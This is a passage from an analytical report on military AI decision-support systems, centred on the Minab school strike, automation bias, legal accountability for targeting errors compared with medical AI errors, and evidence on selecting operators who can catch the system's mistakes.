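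The US government has come close to accepting responsibility but has not formally done so. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In June President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". Both statements appear in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry on 23 October, so accounts of its contents depend on officials who describe it to reporters.

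The UN-backed mission concluded in its September report that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the base next door. This means that the weapon probably worked as planned and that the error came earlier, in choosing or checking the target.

The mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the school, and another the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, were war crimes. Its investigators concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information and rejected its findings. Central Command denied carrying out the Lamerd strike.

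Some lawyers who accept that the school was a civilian building still question the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris calls its war-crimes analysis unconvincing, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case. Their dispute is about criminal responsibility rather than the finding about verification, which concerns what the staff did before the strike and agrees with most of what US officials have told reporters.

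### Four explanations for the mistake

Officials, former officials and reporters have offered four main explanations for the strike. An investigator with access to the records could look for evidence of each.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Stale data and human failure | Other old entries in the database are wrong too, whether or not software selected them |
| Over-reliance on AI | Officers checked targets that came through Maven less than similar targets that colleagues put forward by hand |
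| Compressed time | Mistakes are more common among targets that staff reviewed in a hurry, and staff skipped checks they knew they should make |
| Reduced staff | Mistakes became more common after the staff cuts, and were rarer where specialist reviewers still took part |

Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the school strike in Iran, since nearly every account includes it. Such data can cause this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame the people who gather intelligence and build target lists before a war. They describe the changes at the site as subtle and say AI would have been unlikely to miss them.

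That defence of AI goes further than the evidence. New entrances and a painted sports field are not very subtle, and nobody has published a test of whether Maven would have recognised them. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate dropped below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Those figures are old, and recognising a vehicle is different from noticing that a barracks has become a school, but they give little reason to assume that the software would have done better than the analysts.

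The mistake began with the stale entry, but several people had a chance to catch it. Official accounts of whether over-reliance on AI contributed have changed. In March, officials thought AI was an unlikely cause. By September, officials familiar with the inquiry included heavy reliance on AI among the failures, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

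Both accounts could be true. People mislabeled the entry in the database, and software may then have moved it from a large store of possible targets to a short list of recommended ones. An officer who saw it there could have assumed that a person or a system had recently confirmed it, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had feared. To show that this happened at Minab, investigators would need to know whether the officers could easily have opened a recent image and whether they did. Without that information, "heavy reliance on AI" could mean automation bias or just a procedure that required staff to work from Maven's list.

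The missiles hit the school about an hour into the campaign, so planners had almost certainly selected it before the first day's rush began. The calculation of 86 seconds per target therefore does not directly support the view that time pressure explains the strike. Any shortage of time must have come earlier, while staff were preparing the opening strikes.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that senior officials had received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and bypassed them. Common Dreams adds that the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. If this is accurate, the senior officials knew the data was old and decided to go ahead. That would be a decision about how much risk to accept, much like the reported decision to use Lavender's names after one test, and teaching junior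 analysts about automation bias would not have changed it.

Staff cuts are the weakest explanation for the original error. The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams by 90 per cent under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Michigan Public (2026), but the label had been wrong since at least 2016, long before the cuts. The cuts could still help explain why nobody caught the error in the final review, since these teams worked with commanders to make sure targets were military sites.

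Asking what would have prevented the strike makes the explanations easier to compare. If someone had copied the 2019 note into the official database, even staff in a hurry would probably have removed the school from the list. More time would have helped only if staff had used it to check sources other than the folder. Removing the AI might have changed which targets planners chose first, but the database would still have listed the school as a naval building.

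### Changes to Maven and to target review

Central Command has since tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to the Maven software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also receive more information from public sources.

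These changes address part of what went wrong. Public maps and websites are independent of the Defense Intelligence Agency's database, and a working check of the database against them would probably have flagged the Minab school.

Maven cannot correct the official database. If Maven flags a "naval building" as a possible school, a person still has to change the database entry. If nobody does, the correction will exist in one system and the old label in another, as happened with the analyst's note in 2019. A planner who later uses the database without Maven, or after a network failure, could select the same building again.

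The new flags will also create work. Suppose staff run the check on 5,500 planned targets, of which 55 are civilian buildings, and it flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the military targets. It would produce about 322 flags, of which about 50, or 15 per cent, would be correct. If each flag took a team an hour to resolve, ten teams would need about 32 hours. The cry-wolf effect could then lead staff to dismiss the flags.

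In the same example, five or six civilian buildings would receive no flag. The check would still make the list much safer, because civilian buildings would make up about 0.1 per cent of unflagged targets, down from 1 per cent of all targets before the check. But officers may treat the absence of a flag as confirmation that a target is military. An enemy could also exploit the public sources, for instance by listing a barracks on an online map as a clinic. Each false listing that analysts discovered would make them less likely to believe genuine ones.

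Better flags would also not stop senior officials from bypassing warnings, as CNN's sources said they did. To prevent that, a warning about old intelligence would have to suspend the target until a named person had checked it, and any commander who overrode the suspension would have to record a reason. The published descriptions of the new procedures do not mention such a rule.

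## Who answers for an error in military and commercial use

Requiring commanders to record why they overrode a warning does little unless someone can later hold them accountable for the decision. Two hypothetical errors show how much accountability differs between military and commercial use. In the first, an AI-DSS recommends that US forces strike a weapons store abroad. An analyst, a targeting officer, a legal adviser and a commander all accept the recommendation, but the building is actually a clinic, and the strike kills 12 people inside. In the second, a hospital's software recommends too high a dose of chemotherapy. A doctor prescribes it, and the patient suffers serious harm.

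### The wrong strike

The most serious possible charge is a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would normally have to prove that the officers meant to attack civilians or a civilian building. Officers who honestly believed the building was a weapons store would not have had that intent. Some courts have accepted less than intent, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that recklessness could be enough. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, so the officers, if tried at all, would be much more likely to face American military justice.

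Command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It would add little here because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and software is not a subordinate that can commit one.

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs US service members, punishes neglect of duty and requires less proof than the Rome Statute. Orenstein, whose analysis of the Minab school strike appears in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), considers Article 92 the more realistic route. A prosecutor would have to show only that a legal duty existed and that someone culpably neglected it. But if no order or regulation required the targeting officer to open a recent image, it would be hard to punish him for not doing so.

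A state can break the law of war even if none of its officers commits a crime. According to an analysis in Lawfare, calling the Minab strike a mistake does not excuse the United States if its forces failed to take the necessary precautions, such as keeping no-strike lists up to date. A state answers for such a breach mainly to other states, and an international court usually needs both states' consent to hear a claim.

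The victims' families would have great difficulty suing the US government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some suits over federal employees' negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in foreign countries. It also protects officials' policy choices, such as which equipment to buy.

The company that made the software has less protection. *Boyle* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards. The US Supreme Court held that a supplier can avoid liability under state law for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about. The Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) explains that this defense generally does not cover stock products or defects that the specifications did not address.

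That test is hard to apply to machine learning. A contract might require a classifier to label 90 per cent of a set of test images correctly, but no official would have specified a particular error, such as mistaking a clinic for a weapons store. A company could reply that the government had approved the error rate, and courts have not settled which argument is right.

If a software developer is sued over a strike, its best defence may be that officers approved it. In *Hencely*, the court left open the possibility of barring suits over conduct that can fairly be considered the military's own decision. The officers' approval is meant to catch the software's errors, but it could also protect the developer from liability for them.

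*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) says that military contractors are indemnified against product liability. That is too broad, since *Boyle* protects them from liability for only some defects, and the Supreme Court had refused them general immunity in wartime the day before the article appeared. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expected the ruling to make contractors reconsider their risks and prices.

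### The wrong dose

The patient has a more direct route to compensation. In both the United States and Germany, she would have to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury. The doctor's intentions do not matter. To decide whether there was a breach, American lay juries usually choose between experts hired by the two sides, while German judges rely heavily on independent experts appointed by the court (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

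Someone injured by an error might sue the software's developer. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove that it was defective but not that the developer was careless. American courts differ on whether software counts as a product. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* finds that traditional doctrine places liability squarely on clinicians, and that the shares of developers and hospitals are unclear.

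Regulators and insurers can act even if the patient never sues. A licensing board can restrict the doctor's right to practise. German professional rules require doctors to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that keeps paying for the same kind of error has a reason to raise premiums or demand changes. American insurers must report malpractice payments to a national database that hospitals consult when they hire. If the software counts as a medical device, US hospitals must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths it may have caused, and the agency can seek a recall.

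| Who may have to answer | Wrong strike by US forces | Wrong dose in a US or German hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The person who accepted the advice | Military discipline for neglect; a war-crimes charge usually needs intent | Negligence claim; licensing board |
| The superior or employer | Commander, for personal neglect or subordinates' crimes | Hospital, for its staff's negligence or its own |
| The supplier | Possible suit, with special defences for contractors | Possible suit over a defective product |
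| Who pays the victim | Usually nobody, unless the government chooses to | The doctor's, hospital's or supplier's insurer, if the claim succeeds |

Accountability in commercial use is also imperfect, because many injured patients never learn that anyone made a mistake, and lawsuits are slow and expensive. But a hospital that ignores a faulty program can expect to lose money over its errors, whereas an air force that strikes the wrong building abroad may lose only the weapon and some of its reputation.

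### Too little blame and too much

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that AI could leave a gap in responsibility. As *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* recounts it, he imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The machine has learned from experience, so neither its programmers nor its commander could fully predict or control its choice. It seems unfair to blame them and pointless to punish the machine.

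An AI-DSS does not create quite the same gap, because a person approves each strike. Crootof describes a gap that does apply, in which the victims of a real accident have no right to a remedy. Nobody is criminally liable if nobody acted wilfully, and the state is not responsible if it broke no international rule. She points to two US strikes in Afghanistan that the government called tragic. The first hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the second killed ten misidentified civilians in 2021. She proposes compensating civilians for accidents without requiring proof that anyone broke the law.

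The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A targeting officer given 20 seconds to review each name would fit this description if an inquiry blamed him for a wrong approval and ignored whoever had set the pace.

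A court-martial that convicted only the targeting officer who approved the clinic as a target would blame him too much, and the people who chose the database and the quota too little. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* therefore argues for placing more responsibility on institutions. It gives the example of a commander whose drone is clearing a room and kills someone in a split second. No commander could reliably intervene in time, so it would be unfair to hold the commander fully responsible.

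Existing law obliges the people who plan and approve attacks to verify their targets, and it obliges states to make sure they do. These duties are often said to settle who is responsible for an error. That is right about a mistaken strike on a clinic, for example, if the officers skipped a feasible check, but the argument is weaker when each person did roughly what the job required and relied on the previous person's work.

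### A chain of reliance at Bagram

*Hencely* did not involve AI, but its facts are a useful test because the Army investigated and published its findings. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, built a suicide vest at Bagram, a US air base in Afghanistan where he worked in a vehicle yard. His attack killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him.

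Several people could have stopped Nayeb. The Army screened him, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban and approved him anyway. A subcontractor of Fluor, the company that supplied much of the base's labour, hired him. Fluor's staff let him borrow tools that his job did not require. They were supposed to keep him in constant view outside his work site, but relied on a sign-out sheet that another Afghan employee ran. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he was missing. Investigators found that Fluor's supervisors poorly understood who was responsible for watching him.

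The Army could still name Fluor as primarily responsible, because the contract and the base's rules required the company to supervise him. This supports the reply that existing law can assign responsibility even when many people are involved. Fluor could not escape responsibility by showing that each supervisor thought someone else was watching him.

The case also shows the limits of that reply. Hencely needed almost ten years and a 6–3 Supreme Court decision just to establish that his suit could go ahead. The suit also concerns Fluor's failures, while the Army's own decision to approve a man with known Taliban ties is much better protected from lawsuits.

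At Minab, too, several people seem to have relied on a label that others had entered or reviewed. The United States had a duty to verify the target and cannot excuse itself by showing that each officer trusted a colleague. But each officer could say that their job was to use the official database, not to audit it. Existing law therefore makes it easier to hold the state responsible than to hold individuals responsible, but the state is also the hardest party for victims to sue.

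### Whether answerability makes people check

Accountability might also prevent errors by making people more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with an automated aid in simulated flight. According to the summary in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), automation bias fell when participants were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A targeting officer who answers for the number of folders he clears would have no similar reason to check them.

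*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a task closer to military work. Fifty-two students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but this does not show that the feeling caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. The experiment may have added little accountability because pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives and can lose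 their licences. The same could be true of military officers.

Telling people they are responsible may also do little unless they know what to look for. Kupfer and colleagues had participants choose job applicants using an AI dashboard. Some received general information, some learned that the system could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors increased checking on some measures, but the reminder of responsibility did not. Participants who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

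Requiring people to give reasons does not guarantee better judgment either. In two experiments without automation, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) made people justify a random selection of their judgments. Having to justify them lowered people's confidence but did not change their accuracy. A targeting officer who has to write a paragraph for each approval might become less sure of his decisions without making better ones.

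Timing and audience seem to matter too. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a 1999 review of research on accountability between people. Accountability usually helped most when people learned, before making a decision, that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know what their audience thought. People who know what the audience wants can give that answer instead of working out their own. A commander who has already praised the software's speed is therefore a poor choice to review how carefully his staff use it.

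### Military training and the sense of agency

Soldiers also work under orders, which could weaken their sense that they cause what they do. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) studied this in Belgium with real electric shocks in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*. In each pair of participants, one could press a key, either by choice or on the experimenter's orders, to give the other a painful shock in return for money. They later swapped roles.

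Each key press produced a tone after a short delay, and participants estimated how long the delay was. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they feel they caused the outcome, so the estimates serve as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. The researchers also recorded the brain's response to the tone as a sign of how strongly participants processed the outcome.

The first study compared 39 civilian students with 38 cadets at the start of officer training. The civilians' estimates suggested less agency under orders than in free choice, while the cadets' estimates hardly differed between the two. The second study compared 28 new cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years' training and 27 privates. Only the senior cadets' estimates, like the civilians', suggested less agency under orders. The senior cadets' brain response to the tone was nearly as strong under orders as in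 free choice (10.7 against 10.9 microvolts), while the privates' was weaker in both conditions (6.9 and 7.8).

Caspar and colleagues suggest that obeying orders reduces the sense of agency and that officer training, which stresses accountability, may restore it. The time estimates are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the researchers standardised them around each person's own average, which removes differences in overall level. The estimates can show that new cadets felt much the same under orders as in free choice, but not whether they felt little agency in both or a lot. Even the senior cadets' estimates suggested less agency under orders.

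The study also compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through training. The groups differed in education, with senior cadets holding master's degrees and privates needing only an elementary school certificate. Selection is a less likely explanation, because the new cadets who later stayed in the academy showed a weaker sense of agency than those who left. Almost nobody disobeyed, so the study cannot show whether a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse a bad order.

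More recent work suggests that refusing an order feels different to military personnel. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even to spare someone harm. Neither study used AI. Officers may not experience an AI system's recommendations as orders, but they might if their commander expects them to accept nearly all of them. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the design of military decision-support systems could itself weaken users' sense of responsibility.

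### A strike with no record of AI use

Nobody can answer for how they used a system if there is no record that they used it. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine learning had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq.

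When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had contributed, the command first said that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. If the second statement is true, the first is weak evidence that AI was not used, because investigators who could not tell whether officers had used it would find no indication either way. Airwars had read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind a target.

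The missing record matters even if the software made no mistake. Al-Rawi's brother said the missile hit a parked car a few metres from him. The software might have identified the car correctly while the officers failed to see a person nearby. It might also have marked the wrong car, or had nothing to do with the strike. Each possibility calls for a different correction, and without the record the command cannot tell which one to make.

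His family received a condolence letter in the name of the Department of Defense, but the letter did not describe the circumstances of the strike. They say they received no payment. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent (*‘We want to use it for everything’*, 2026) that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes.

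Good records can help show whether a person or a system made an error, as they did for the USS Vincennes. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, but the recordings and the crew's testimony show that a sailor entered that label. An equivalent record for an AI-DSS would include the recommendation as the officer saw it, the model version, the age of the data, the documents each person opened and the decision each person made.

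The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. The first reader can see from the notice where a report came from, but an investigator can use it only if it stays attached when somebody copies a coordinate from the report into a target folder.

### Checking and self-protection

Records can also make people follow the software to protect themselves. Some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the scan, and *Radiologist burnout* describes this as a source of stress when the findings are false alarms. A radiologist who dismisses a finding leaves evidence that a patient's lawyer could use if a cancer later appears, so the easiest protection is to order another test, whether or not the patient needs it.

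Experiments on liability suggest this fear has some basis. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI system and whose decision had harmed a patient. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The doctor gave either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and the AI had recommended either that dose or the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

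| Raters | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

American adults rated the same treatment about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians rated the nonstandard dose clearly higher when the AI had recommended it, and German adults did the same for the standard dose. The other differences in the two German groups were small enough to be chance. All the averages were above the middle of the scale (the physicians' 60.07 is an obvious misprint for 6.07), so disagreeing with the AI did not make the doctor look plainly negligent. But a doctor who thinks only about a possible lawsuit has a reason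 to agree with the AI.

Accountable people may also choose the adviser that their audience prefers. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, point out that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. Officers whose superiors have invested heavily in an AI-DSS could easily conclude that accepting its advice is safer for their careers.

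Career incentives could greatly lower the certainty an officer requires before approving a strike. Suppose that a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a miss, so he should approve a strike only when he is at least 90 per cent sure that the target is hostile. If he expects a missed attack to damage his career three times as much as a wrong strike would, it is in his own interest to approve whenever he is more than 25 per cent sure. He could reasonably expect this in a force that investigates every attack on its troops but leaves many civilian deaths uncounted.

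Accountability is most likely to encourage checking when officers know in advance that they will answer for the accuracy of their decisions, and when reviewers examine acceptances as closely as refusals. It is likely to encourage officers to accept the software's recommendations to protect themselves when only those who override it have to explain their decisions, or when punishment depends on how the decision turned out. These conclusions come from small experiments and studies of imagined lawsuits, and nobody has tested them on officers approving real targets. They also apply only to officers with the time and access to check. If a commander's quota makes checking impossible, the commander should have to explain the errors.

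## Evidence on selecting operators

Some officers will catch more of a system's errors than others, even when they all have time to check and know they will answer for their decisions. To select these officers in advance, an armed force needs a test that predicts how well they will work with the system, including when it is wrong. The test should also measure something that a short course could not teach more cheaply.

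Scoring candidates on accuracy alone can favour the wrong person. Suppose two analysts each review 100 images that software has labelled. One accepts every label. The other rejects 80 per cent of the wrong labels, but also 13 per cent of the right ones.

| Software's labels | Correct decisions by the analyst who accepts everything | Correct decisions by the analyst who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right, 10 wrong | 90 | 86 |
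| 60 right, 40 wrong | 60 | 84 |

When the software works well, analysts who never check its advice score higher than those who do, but they score much lower in conditions it handles badly. A useful test therefore has to measure separately how often each candidate accepts wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

A selection test also needs to include many cases of wrong advice. If only ten labels are wrong, a candidate who normally accepts 20 per cent of wrong labels has about a one in eight chance of accepting four or more, and would then look like someone who normally accepts 40 per cent or more.

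### Attention, spatial ability and memory

The closest military research on personal traits comes from experiments in which people supervised ground robots. In one by Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, whose paper is reprinted in the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013), 30 civilians managed four or eight simulated robots while searching the robots' video for insurgents and bombs. Some had help from RoboLeader, a software agent that proposed new routes.

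People who did better on tests of spatial ability, such as comparing rotated cubes, found more targets. They also opened the robots' video feeds more often, with a correlation of 0.45. With 30 people, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.7. Attentional control, the ability to focus and shift attention, had no significant effect on the number of targets found. RoboLeader made no mistakes in this experiment, so the results cannot show which operators would have caught one.

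In a second experiment, 40 people also had to watch gauges and answer messages, and RoboLeader was right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. Spatial ability again helped with visual searching, while attentional control and video-gaming experience affected how well people handled all the tasks together. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011), apparently an earlier account of the same experiment, found that attentional control mattered most for the gauges and messages. An operator chosen for attentional control might therefore keep up with messages better but be no better at rejecting a bad recommendation.

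Other results link attentional control more directly to reliance. Chen (2011) found in *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment* that attentional control significantly affected how people dealt with unreliable automation. Chen and Barnes also cite an earlier experiment in which people with poor attentional control were more prone to complacency. The trait is therefore promising to test, but the robot experiments measured it with a questionnaire about people's own habits, and candidates who wanted the job could easily give answers that made them look good.

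The best operators for one version of a system may not be the best for the next. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), 30 civilians supervised a convoy of three vehicles while looking out for armed people. They worked without help, with a software agent called RoboLeader keeping the vehicles the right distance apart, or with RoboLeader also planning routes. People with low spatial ability performed better as the automation increased, but those with high spatial ability got worse at the highest level. More automation helped only the people who rated their attentional control highly.

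The groups in that comparison had only about 15 people each, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. If it does, an armed force would have to revalidate its test whenever an update changed how much of the work the software did. RoboLeader also raised the situation awareness of people with low spatial ability almost to the level of the rest, so better software might reduce the differences between operators that make selection useful.

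The evidence on working memory, the ability to hold and update information while using it, is weaker. *A systematic narrative review of the involvement of executive functions* covers 12 studies of pilots and finds mixed results, especially for basic flying by experienced pilots. The review's explanation is that these pilots do routine tasks automatically and may hardly use working memory for them. Working memory could matter more when something breaks the routine, as a wrong AI recommendation should, but this is conjecture.

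People may also follow an aid because they trust it more than they trust themselves. In Holbrook's simulated drone mission, students who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had been more confident in it than students who changed theirs. This does not mean that confident people make better operators, since a confident officer who is usually wrong will reject good advice. A selection test could record how sure candidates are of their answers before they see any advice, then compare their confidence with their accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust in AI would be less useful, since such scores did not predict which West Point cadets followed wrong advice.

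Some influences on performance change from hour to hour. A recruitment test cannot measure, for example, how tired an officer will be in the third week of a campaign. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) examined whether workload, fatigue, trust and engagement predict how people cope when automation fails in simulated air traffic control.

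### Choosing air traffic controllers and drone crews

Air traffic controllers also watch screens for rare dangers, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has spent years studying how to select them. *The Validity of the Air Traffic Selection and Training (AT-SAT) Test Battery* (Broach, Byrne and colleagues, 2013) describes the FAA's aptitude test. Its tasks include reading dials, spotting changing targets and directing aircraft on a simple simulated radar. Researchers have compared the scores with three sets of results.

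| People tested | What researchers compared with the score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 serving controllers of aircraft en route | Ratings by colleagues and supervisors, and a computer-based job test | 0.52 |
| 302 serving airport tower controllers | The same kinds of measure | 0.42 |
| 1,950 new controllers hired in 2007–2009 | Whether they later qualified at their first post | 0.13 |

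Only the last figure measures how well the test predicts later performance, because the serving controllers took the test at about the same time as researchers measured their work. Their experience may have improved both their scores and their measured performance. The new controllers took two to three years to qualify, and training could change their performance during that time. The sample also left out applicants the FAA rejected and recruits who failed its academy. Correcting for the narrow range of scores among those hired raises the correlation only to 0.19.

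A test with a correlation this low can still be useful when training takes years. Broach and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which scoring ten points higher on the test raises a typical recruit's chance of qualifying from 80 to about 87 per cent. The model fitted the data poorly, so this is a rough estimate. But if an armed force tries a test on its current analysts and finds a correlation of 0.5, it should expect the test to work much less well on recruits.

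The FAA changed the weights of the parts of its selection test for air traffic controllers because Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower than white applicants, and women lower than men. It expected about 67 per cent of applicants to pass, but more than 90 per cent did. It still made some use of the scores by considering applicants in the highest score band first. Armed forces that select on spatial ability or gaming experience would need to check for similar differences between groups.

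Much of the selection of controllers happens after the aptitude test. In the past, fewer than 4 per cent of applicants successfully completed all the tests, classes, simulations and supervised work with live traffic. The equivalent for a targeting officer would be a probation period in which an experienced colleague independently repeats the officer's checks. This would take up scarce experts' time but reveal errors that no aptitude test could predict.

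There is less published evidence on selecting drone crews. Chen and Barnes cite US Air Force researchers who interviewed 53 experts about the abilities the work requires. The experts considered spatial ability important for both pilots and sensor operators, and they also ranked attentional control highly. Interviewing experts is a sensible way to decide what to test, but it does not show that people with high scores do the job better. A sensor operator who steers a camera may also need different abilities from a targeting officer who reads a folder.

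Anyone with an account can use ordinary commercial software such as a spreadsheet or a chatbot, and that is usually acceptable because most mistakes are easy to correct. Maven's growth to more than 100,000 users looks more like the spread of office software than the licensing of controllers. Most of those users probably need no special test, since a supply clerk can query a stock list without much risk. But having an account does not show that someone is fit to vet or approve targets.

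### Whether some people are better at working with AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. It estimated each person's ability separately in the two conditions and found a correlation of 0.34 between them, which rose to 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone. The analyst who performs best alone may therefore not be the one who performs best with AI.

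Riedl and Weidmann found that people whose messages took more account of what information the model had did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. Good writing could explain part of this result, because they used language models to score this perspective-taking from the same kind of messages that produced the answers. They controlled for length, effort and spelling, but acknowledge that they cannot establish cause.

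Riedl and Weidmann's study gives reason to look for lasting differences in how well people work with AI, but armed forces cannot yet use its findings to select operators. Most participants answered only about three questions without the model, and the study makes no claims about any individual's ability, as a selection test must. Participants also had a conversation with the model, whereas a military analyst often sees only a label on an image.

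A second dataset in the same paper is closer to the analyst's job. It covers 1,621 people who answered questions alone or with one-way advice and explanations from an AI system. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Participants' readiness to defer to the AI also varied widely, in some tasks almost as much as the quality of their own judgment. Riedl and Weidmann point out that a person's accuracy with AI would therefore change with the AI's error rate, as it did for the two hypothetical analysts above.

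### Different tests for different jobs

"Operator" covers jobs that need different abilities, so one test is unlikely to suit them all.

| Job | What the person has to do well | What a test could include |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who checks data | Search images, compare sources and notice what is missing | Past images with some wrong labels and some objects the software missed |
| Officer who approves under time pressure | Find the weak point in a case, and delay or refuse when necessary | Target folders with hidden flaws, amid interruptions and pressure to hurry |
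| Specialist who maintains and evaluates the system | Measure errors and recognise when conditions have changed | Records from a model whose accuracy has fallen in one region |

No validated selection test exists for any of these jobs with a military AI decision-support system. The research on spatial ability is most relevant to the analyst because it concerns visual search. The research on attentional control may be relevant to the approving officer, but nobody has shown that attentional control predicts which officers will refuse a bad strike.

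An armed force could build selection tests from past cases with known outcomes. Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, recommend evaluating new cockpit aids with several measures of performance and realistic scenarios, including difficult and unusual ones. Their advice concerns technology, but the same approach would suit testing candidates.

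The force would then need to track the candidates on the job and see whether their scores predicted how many planted errors they caught. At first it should also appoint some people with middling scores, under close supervision, because otherwise it could not find out whether they would have done worse than the highest scorers.

### AI specialists and the shortage of targeting staff

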